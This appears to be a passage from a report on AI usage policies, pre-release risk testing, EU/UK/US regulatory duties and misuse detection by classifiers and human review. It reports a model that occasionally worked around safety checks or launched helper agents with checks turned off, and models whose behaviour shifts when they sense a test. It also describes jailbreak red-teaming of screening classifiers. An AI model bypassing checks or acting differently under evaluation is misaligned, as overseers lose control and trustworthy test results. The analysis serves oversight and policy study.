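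The rules fit the products worst on medical advice. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 while its service terms still declared the services "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They see a similar tension in Claude for Healthcare, which Anthropic launched the same month. Their argument seems weaker there, because hospitals employ the clinicians whose review Anthropic requires. Anthropic has since clarified that general information about a condition is exempt from this requirement, and that an insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full, but not reject one, without human review.

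Character.AI, a companion service, forbids its users to "seek to receive or provide" medical advice, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. A user who asks a companion about a headache technically breaches this rule. The company seems unlikely to enforce it, and the clause probably serves mainly to limit the company's liability.

Google's policy, last dated December 2024, is the oldest of the four companies' dated texts. Google told users in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that even the December 2024 revision introduced no new rules.

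### When another business builds on the model

Anthropic's policy also binds companies that use Claude through the API or a cloud provider, and the end users of their products. A pupil who uses a homework app built on Claude is therefore subject to rules he has probably never seen. The app must tell him that he is talking to an AI, but it does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

A business that offers Claude to its own users is responsible for how they use it, and Anthropic can suspend the business if they break the rules. The business can largely choose how to prevent violations. Anthropic suggests requiring accounts, screening prompts before they reach Claude, and suspending repeat offenders. A business can also choose to send Anthropic an identifier for each user, which it should first hash, meaning convert into a string that doesn't reveal who the person is. If one user sends many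 requests for malware, Anthropic can then tell that they came from the same user without knowing who it is, and the business can remove that user alone.

OpenAI used to check applications before they went live. It stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped registration that November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT. Since 20 November 2026, it has again required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps with an OpenAI-powered feature. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also lists clearer restrictions on using its models to train rival ones. An intermediary can hide who is doing this, so OpenAI probably requires approval to protect its business as well as for safety.

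Approved customers can get exceptions. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it adjusts safeguards for customers who meet its criteria so that they can do work the system would otherwise block. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each limited to a named partner and use. Both companies also make special arrangements for governments, which can lead to disputes over the rules themselves. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Klyman had warned two years earlier that private contracts could differ from the published policy, leaving the public and regulators misinformed about how customers use a model.

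### What the provider can still see

Many businesses want zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of a request after processing it. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it also hides misuse that an attacker spreads over many sessions and accounts, where each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model in 2026. Many customers in regulated industries found the model difficult to use on those terms.

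Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise that followed in September, after talks with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. The systems send any warning directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

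This design works well when a bank has a rogue employee or a thief has stolen its password, because the bank wants to know. It works less well when the customer is the problem, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic's announcement gives no rule for a customer that ignores its warnings. The risk is small while the customers are large, regulated companies, but Help Net Security cautions in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the companies consulted were "a self-selected group of large buyers". Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, so it went without the records it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse.

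A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot see how people use it. Brambleway, the imaginary company from the previous section, runs such a model on its own machines, so the developer's usage policy is only a licence condition. Klyman found that nobody had yet tested in court whether such conditions are enforceable, and that few people had the job of enforcing them. The conditions may still deter honest companies from prohibited uses.

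### What the law requires of the text

In the EU, Article 14 of the DSA governs how intermediaries of any size write and apply such rules. Their terms must explain any restrictions on what users may provide and how the company enforces them, including its use of algorithms and human reviewers, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". The company must tell users about significant changes and apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to add a short summary of ChatGPT's terms and publish the terms in the official languages of every member state where it offers the service.

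Article 14 does not list what a company must allow, so a clear ban on lawful erotica is probably permitted. Vague rules are more open to challenge. Midjourney, which is probably an intermediary because it stores and shares its users' images, reserves the right to act against users who "violate the spirit of these guidelines". That wording is hard to call unambiguous. But the article concerns information that users provide, such as a prompt or an uploaded photo. It may not cover a model's refusal to write something, because the answer is arguably the company's own speech. If it doesn't, the restrictions that users meet most often fall outside the article.

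The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include their usage policy in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office and in the information they give to companies that build on the model. Klyman notes that the Act does not require providers to enforce the policy or to prohibit any particular use in it. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, so Brambleway may not receive this information.

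### Rules without a vote

Klyman writes that "developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use". Midjourney openly tells users that its decision-making "is not a democracy". Davidson and colleagues add that researchers often have to guess what vague terms mean, and that the terms change at random intervals. Companies can also restrict the people who would check their work. OpenAI's policy, for example, bans "unsolicited safety testing". More than 350 researchers and advocates have signed an open letter calling for legal protection for such research.

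The companies reply that they need flexible rules because misuse changes quickly. Anthropic's record supports this. It published its findings on fake news networks in September 2026 and had the new section in force two months later, a speed few legislatures could match. State control also doesn't guarantee rules that the public would choose. Chinese guidance lists 31 risks that providers must address, and the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek accordingly prohibit "subverting state power".

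The need for speed is a good argument for letting companies write their own rules on malware, where attackers adapt every week, but a poor one for rules on campaigning or erotica, where the companies face much the same risks and disagree about values. Among outsiders, customers seem to have the most influence on those choices. Users' complaints led Anthropic to loosen its political rules, and large banks helped to decide who reads the logs. Public input would not solve the problem of enforcement. *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (Bloomberg Law, January 2026) reported that Grok had produced sexualised images of minors, which its maker's policy already prohibited.

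## Assessing risk before and after release

Companies test models before release, partly to catch failures like Grok's, in which a model does what its maker's policy forbids. They designed most of these tests before the law required them to assess risk, and focused mainly on misuse and dangerous capabilities. The laws now cover other risks too, especially in the EU.

### Testing the rules, the model and the product

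In the simplest policy test, a tester sends a single prompt asking for something the usage policy forbids, such as a message for grooming a child, and checks whether the model refuses. The tester also sends harmless prompts on the same subject, such as a parent's question about how groomers work, to catch needless refusals.

Multi-turn tests cover a whole conversation because people rarely state a harmful aim in their first message. A fraudster might ask how banks check a caller's identity, then which mistakes call-centre staff make, and only then ask for a script for calling the bank. The first two questions could just as well come from someone who trains bank staff.

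Anthropic uses its own models to grade the answers, with people as an additional check. This lets a small team test far more conversations than it could read. But a grader from the same family as the tested model may miss the same problems, so the human check probably matters most where a rule is vague.

Invented prompts can also miss what users really do. OpenAI therefore tests with difficult requests from real use and with red-teaming, in which people try to break the model's defences. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor in both kinds of test. Some of the severe cases contain no explicit harmful request, so the model has to recognise the danger from the context.

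Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker if it did not refuse. Testers often use a version without safeguards, because an attacker may find a way around them. To assess weapons risks, Anthropic works with government bodies and companies on "uplift" tests, which estimate how much further someone would get with the model's help. To assess hacking risks, testers have the model work on real software, including the Firefox browser.

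Bias tests compare answers that should match. Anthropic sends prompts from opposing political viewpoints and scores the answers for factual accuracy, completeness, equal treatment and consistency. It also adds a person's gender, race or religion to questions about jobs or health care and checks whether the answer changes for no good reason.

The product around the model needs its own tests. For example, Anthropic found a spam risk in its computer-use tool. An ordinary chatbot could already write spam, but a person or another program had to send it. The computer-use tool could also help distribute it, which a test of Claude's written answers would have missed. Before the launch, Anthropic added protections against prompt injection and new detection methods.

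### One model's results and the decision to launch

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

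In the policy tests, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations and rarely refused harmless requests. It did better on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation.

Anthropic had used the same remedy in June, when tests of Mythos 5 found worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem, and that it would work on the training for later models. A system prompt is quick to change, but this one applies only to Anthropic's own app. Businesses that use Claude through the API write their own system prompts, so their users probably did not get the improvement.

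Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, admitted some uncertainty, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

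In a test of influence campaigns, a model version without safeguards scored within the range for the second tier of "harmful manipulation" risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safety checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off, to finish a user's task. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 100,000 cases in a billion responses.

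Anthropic weighs the results, including those of outside testers, rather than letting a single score decide a launch. Where it is unsure, it can tighten the safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company accepted that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model quickly and safely. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

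OpenAI faced a harder decision in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its own framework. OpenAI released the model within seven weeks. *Path to Astra* describes its plan to let only a group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities at first. In both cases the company managed the danger mainly by restricting who could use which abilities.

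A model may recognise any of these tests and behave differently, and this weakness grows as models improve. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, the November model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount a good result. Anthropic does list the problem among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026).

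Assessment also continues after release. OpenAI (2026) updated the GPT-6 Astra card twice in late September. The second update added an appendix on Dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. A company that tested only new models would have had no reason to examine Dots.

### The legal duties side by side

| Duty | What triggers it | How often | Who receives it | What the public sees |
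|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Designation as a very large platform or search engine | Yearly, and before a new function with a likely critical impact | European Commission and a national regulator | Redacted reports, from the second year |
| AI Act, Article 55, through the Code | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Before release; reports on the most capable models normally every six months | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
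| UK illegal content assessment | Being a user-to-user or search service | About yearly, and before a significant change | Ofcom, from the top categories of service; others keep a record | Summaries from the top categories |
| UK children's assessment | Children are likely to use the service | As above | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | A frontier model and revenue above $500 million | Framework reviewed yearly; a report with each new model | The public; a state emergency office also receives summaries on internal use | Redacted framework and reports |
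| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds, from January 2027 | Framework reviewed yearly | The public, with oversight by state regulators | Redacted framework |

### What the DSA requires

Article 34 covers risks from a service's design, from the way it works and from the way people use it. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
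- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must consider how its algorithms, moderation, terms, advertising and data practices affect each risk. It must also look at differences between regions and languages, and keep its supporting documents for at least three years.

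A chatbot's maker may add several functions between two yearly assessments, so the extra assessment before a new function is important. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, companies must send these extra reports to the regulators and eventually publish them. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X made such an assessment before it added Grok's functions. OpenAI will have to decide whether the likely impact of each new feature, such as a longer memory or a new kind of advertisement, is "critical", and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

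Article 35 then requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fit the risks the company found. The examples in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA* include changing a service's design, terms or moderation. The company must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights. For example, if OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse every political question, this would reduce the risk of false election information but also keep voters from getting accurate information from it.

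### What the AI Act and its Code require

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, test their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and secure them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the longest part of the Code of Practice, explains how providers can meet these requirements.

The provider first writes a framework, which sets out how it will judge risk. It must give the AI Office the unredacted text and review it at least every 12 months. For each model, it then works through these steps:

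1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
2. It describes how each harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with its acceptance criteria, which say how much risk is too much.
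4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again, or holds the model back.

The acceptance criteria are mostly tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's thresholds work this way, since its September model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss an ability and someone may later get around a safeguard.

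Each provider, not the AI Office, chooses the risk tiers used to decide whether a model is acceptable. The provider must justify its tiers, but two companies could still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The Office can judge a provider's reasoning from the model report, which explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the Office can check the quality of the test.

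The provider normally hands over the report by the time of release. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Under the Code, the Office can therefore question a launch but has no right to approve it in advance.

After release, the provider must keep monitoring how people use the model and give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the reasoning in its earlier assessment, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

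### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings. The DSA doesn't define the term and instead lists the four groups above. Its strictest duties apply to the services with the largest audiences, on the theory that a modest flaw can affect a whole society if a tenth of the population uses the service. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the products other companies build on those models. Under the Code, a risk must be linked to advanced capabilities to count as systemic, while the model's reach is only a contributing factor.

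Suppose a popular search service runs on an old, cheap model that tells 50 million people the wrong date for an election. The DSA covers that risk, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk probably doesn't, because a weak model could make the same mistake. Suppose instead that a new model has only 2,000 users but could guide one of them through making a nerve agent. The AI Act's definition covers that risk, but the DSA's strictest duties don't apply.

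The difference comes from what legislators were worried about. They negotiated the DSA between 2020 and 2022 with social networks and marketplaces in mind. They added most of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in 2023, after ChatGPT drew attention to the most capable systems. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the AI Act's duties will increasingly apply to models that are no longer at the frontier.

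ChatGPT falls under both the AI Act and the DSA. Under a recital of the AI Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, regulators should presume that a model inside a designated service meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Weapons assistance arguably belongs under "public security" in the DSA, but assessments written for social networks offer little help in measuring it. OpenAI has signed the Code, so in practice it has committed to the more specialised tests anyway.

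### Britain's two assessments

The UK's Online Safety Act requires every service it covers to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content. Ofcom's guidance groups the most serious kinds into 17 categories, including terrorism, grooming, fraud and encouraging suicide. A service that children are likely to use must also assess the risk from legal material that could harm them, including pornography, bullying, violent content, and content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. The company must consider children of different ages separately.

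Under Ofcom's four-step method, a company learns about the kinds of harm, rates the risk of each on its own service, chooses and records its safety measures, and keeps the assessment up to date. Some measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk. Tying measures to ratings makes the British duty more predictable than the DSA's, where each company proposes its own measures, but it also gives companies a reason to rate their services as low-risk.

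The British duties for a chatbot with web search mainly concern the content its searches return. They barely cover an assistant that invents bad medical advice or encourages a user to depend on it, unless the answer is illegal or falls within the listed kinds of harm to children.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies only to "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also給 expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed hundreds of vulnerable users one at a time.

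Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set their risk thresholds, use outside testers, protect their models from theft and decide whether to release them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

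California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. Making a voluntary promise a legal duty is a gain, although it also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and will require similar frameworks.

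Companies can satisfy several of these laws with the same work, though not the DSA. Anthropic has one Frontier Compliance Framework for both SB 53 and the EU's Code, which is possible because both concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### A chatbot with search and advertising

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the Commission designated the service, so its first DSA assessment will have to cover advertising as well as search. The table compares the questions such a service raises with the tests in Anthropic's September system card to show how far existing tests go.

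| Question | Main laws | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give people illegal content? | DSA, UK Act | Harmful requests; child safety | Illegal pages that a search brings up |
| Does it treat some groups worse? | DSA | Bias benchmark | Which groups see which advertisements |
| Does it restrict lawful expression? | DSA | Refusals of harmless requests | Mistaken account bans |
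| Does it harm elections? | DSA | Election integrity; political even-handedness | The effect on real voters |
| Does it harm minors or mental health? | DSA, UK Act | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | The effect of months of use |
| Does it reduce media pluralism? | DSA | None | Which publishers it cites, and how many readers they lose |
| Does it damage civic discourse? | DSA | None | Whether people meet fewer views or argue less with one another |
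| Do advertisements exploit what users confide? | DSA | None | How the system matches advertisements to conversations |
| Can it help to make weapons? | AI Act, SB 53 | Chemical and biological capability tests | Jailbreaks that nobody has found yet |
| Can it carry out cyberattacks? | AI Act, SB 53 | Hacking tests on real software | What a skilled team could add |
| Can it escape human control? | AI Act, SB 53 | Alignment audits | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
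| Can it manipulate large populations? | AI Act | Simulated influence campaigns | The effect on real people |

All of the AI Act's questions have at least an imperfect test, because companies were already studying these dangers when experts wrote the Code. The questions that lack tests are the DSA's.

Media pluralism shows why they are hard to fill. Suppose thousands of people in Slovenia ask ChatGPT about a court ruling, and it always bases its answer on the same newspaper. Each answer could be accurate, balanced and harmless, so the model would pass every test in the card, but other newspapers could lose the visitors whose visits fund their reporting. To detect this, OpenAI would have to collect many answers in each language, count which publishers they cite, and compare the number of readers who click through with the number who came from ordinary search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that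 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already studying whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. OpenAI could adapt its approach.

Effects on civic discourse are even harder to assess, because researchers don't agree on what a healthy level would be. OpenAI could at least measure narrower things, such as whether users who ask about a disputed policy see more than one serious position. Advertising is easier to assess because OpenAI controls the system that selects the advertisements. It can send in test conversations about debt or illness and record which advertisements appear beside them.

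### What researchers found in the first platform reports

The first large platforms already had to assess their risks in 2023, and they published the reports in late November 2024. Albert (2024) noted in *DSA risk assessment reports* that the release immediately raised questions about timing, redactions and formats. The reports are hard to compare because each company chose how to organise its own. For instance, Bernard (2024) found in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* that Meta divided Article 34's list into seven risks and added an eighth category for deceptive and misleading content.

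The second round did not satisfy critics either. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined what the reports say about civic discourse and elections and found "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". The groups want platforms to examine how their basic design affects public debate, and to publish indicators that outsiders could use to check whether a safeguard works. The second demand seems more important, because a platform can list many safeguards without showing that any of them had an effect.

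The companies respond largely in their reports, where they describe their existing safeguards and assess the remaining risk. They can also fairly point out that they have had to invent their own methods, and Liberties and EPD themselves ask the Commission to clarify what it expects. The DSA lets companies redact confidential information and details that could expose security weaknesses, but outsiders then cannot check the missing parts. They can check for edits made after publication, because Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* keeps independent copies and tracks changes.

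Regulators have given mixed signals about how well platforms manage risk. They published a joint overview of the main risks in November 2025, and Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* reported that they considered the platforms' management of those risks "generally effective". The Polish regulator UKE also called the measures effective in its summary, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. The European Board for Digital Services was more cautious in its second overview, in July 2026, writing that neither edition singled out any practice as "best" or "good" and that nothing in the new one was guidance or a judgment on compliance.

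That caution protects any later enforcement, but it leaves companies without a standard to aim for. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs" that fails to deliver the risk-based approach the DSA promises. The Commission has been more specific in individual cases. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of details about its own marketplace. A chatbot company that just attached its system card to a list of Article 34 risks could face a similar objection.

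OpenAI has no earlier chatbot assessment to follow, because the 25 services whose reports the Board used for its second overview were all platforms or conventional search engines. OpenAI's assessment is due by January 2027, but according to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, the duty to publish begins only in the second year. The public may have to wait until 2028 to read it.

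## Detecting misuse: automated screening, human review and investigations

A company chooses the prompts it tests a model with before release, but after release it has to find misuse among everything people type, most of which is harmless. Software does nearly all of this searching.

### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Automated tools on ChatGPT check prompts, uploads and the model's answers, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Checking the answers matters because a vague prompt can produce a harmful reply. The company decides how high a classifier's score must be to trigger action. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless conversations.

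The most accurate classifiers are language models, which makes them expensive. Having a second model of similar ability read everything could double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's search for a cheaper method.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained them on artificial examples it generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of chemical weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

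The next version has two stages. The first is a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes internally while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. If the probe's score is high, a second classifier checks the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores.

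Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% slightly overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues also list a later build of the older system that refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the gain from using two stages was a reduction in computation.

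Anthropic tests its screening system by recruiting outsiders to attack it, because a refusal rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests get through when nobody knows how many were made. The outsiders spent about 1,700 hours attacking the two-stage version and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

These results may not carry over to other harms, because questions about nerve agents are unusual enough to stand out, while a fraudster's request can look exactly like a marketer's. Google's probes also failed on long inputs when trained only on short ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes used alone are less accurate than language-model classifiers, so developers often pair the two.

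### Why most flags are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. In a made-up example, people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000, shows real planning of violence. A classifier correctly flags 95% of these, or 950, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, or about 100,000. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 101,000 daily flags are real cases.

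If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag and can do this work for six hours a day, the company needs about 1,400 reviewers on duty every day for this one kind of harm.

The company therefore adds a second, more thorough classifier that checks only the flagged conversations. It keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones.

| Invented example | Real cases left | Harmless conversations left | Share that is real |
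|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second classifier | 855 | about 2,000 | 30% |

About 40 reviewers could now handle the queue. But the second classifier also dropped 95 real cases, so the system misses 145 of the 1,000. The company could catch some of them by lowering the first classifier's threshold. This would create more false flags, but each would lead only to another automated check. For the same reason, Anthropic can let its probe escalate 5.5% of traffic when the full system refuses only 0.05%.

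The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second classifier keeps 2% of the false flags. If it kept 20%, about 20,000 false flags would be left and only 4% of the remaining flags would be real. The harmless conversations that the first classifier flags are the ones that most resemble real planning, such as a novelist's draft of a murder, and a similar classifier will often flag them too. So it helps if the two stages work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

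Companies rarely publish the figures outsiders would need to do this calculation for a real service. The DSA requires intermediaries to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The section on this in OpenAI's report for 2024 gives no error rate. It says that human agents typically review the violations that lead to account terminations, and that a new version of OpenAI's moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test, but neither fact shows how many of the model's flags were wrong.

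### Signals from accounts and groups of conversations

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss misuse made up of ordinary requests. A user might ask for 40 short biographies in one conversation, translations of 300 comments about an election in the next, and a program that posts text on a schedule in a third. Each request could come from an honest customer, but together they suggest a network of fake personas.

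Companies therefore also track each account's behaviour. An automated system at OpenAI records an account's past violations and warns the user. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with the way accounts normally behave. This can reveal a thief using a paying customer's account, since the thief's requests may differ from the customer's usual ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a criminal group used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

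Staff also need ways to connect accounts. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news used 29 Claude accounts in rotation, so no single account showed the scale of the work. To help judge where a group of accounts came from, OpenAI's investigators have looked at the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. None of these signs proves much alone. Plenty of innocent people use a VPN, for example.

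Anthropic also uses a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. Claude first summarises each interaction, then analyses an account's summaries together and looks for concerns that appear only in combination, such as the fake personas above. Anthropic introduced the method to monitor possible hacking and its computer-use tool, with which Claude might take hundreds of small steps in one task.

Another Anthropic tool, Clio, sorts conversations from many users into broad topics. It mainly shows how people use Claude, but a sudden increase in one topic can also alert staff to misuse that no classifier covers. Anthropic used Clio, the summaries and classifiers to find and ban the accounts behind several cases of misuse, including one in which a firm ran fake personas for paying clients.

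Summaries reduce the amount of private text that staff have to read, but they can leave out important context, such as the one sentence that shows the user was joking. A reviewer who sees only the summary wouldn't know that anything was missing. For serious decisions, someone probably has to read the original conversation.

### User reports

Users can flag an answer in ChatGPT or fill in a web form. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company aims to review such reports "as quickly as possible" and to tell people about any resulting enforcement "as appropriate".

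The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI responds to user reports in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held one conversation with ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, and reported harmful answers. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A child who gets no reply has little reason to report again, but this was a small test by a critic of the industry, and it measured whether OpenAI replied, not whether anyone read the reports or acted on them.

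The DSA requires a hosting service to confirm that it has received a notice of illegal content and to tell the sender what it decided. This duty probably did not cover CCDH's reports, because much advice that is dangerous for a 13-year-old is legal. The rule may also not apply to the model's own answers.

### Review queues

When OpenAI's software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer looks at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says the reviewer decides whether the user broke a rule, whether the user may commit violence, and whether the case needs a more detailed review. The reviewer can also dismiss the case or give it a lower priority. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further, using structured criteria to judge the risk and decide, among other things, whether to contact the police.

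Context can change the meaning of a message. "How long until he bleeds out?" could come from a nurse, a gamer or someone standing over a victim. A reviewer may be able to tell which from earlier messages, but those may contain no clues.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the base rate affects their work as much as the software's. In the invented example, the reviewers receive about 2,000 false flags a day. If they clear 95% of them, they still conclude that 100 innocent people a day are planning violence. OpenAI says internal experts regularly check its reviewers' work and retrain reviewers who show patterns of error, but it doesn't publish how often the reviewers are wrong.

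Human reviewers probably never see most violations. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes checking each ban, the checks would take more than 5,000 hours of work a day, so software almost certainly decides most of them. Many of these cases may be simple, such as fraudulent sign-ups.

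### How investigators follow organised groups

Review queues deal with one user at a time, but organised scammers and state propagandists use many accounts, return after bans and do much of their work on other services. The large developers therefore employ investigators to follow them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what a group was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's classifiers and rules.

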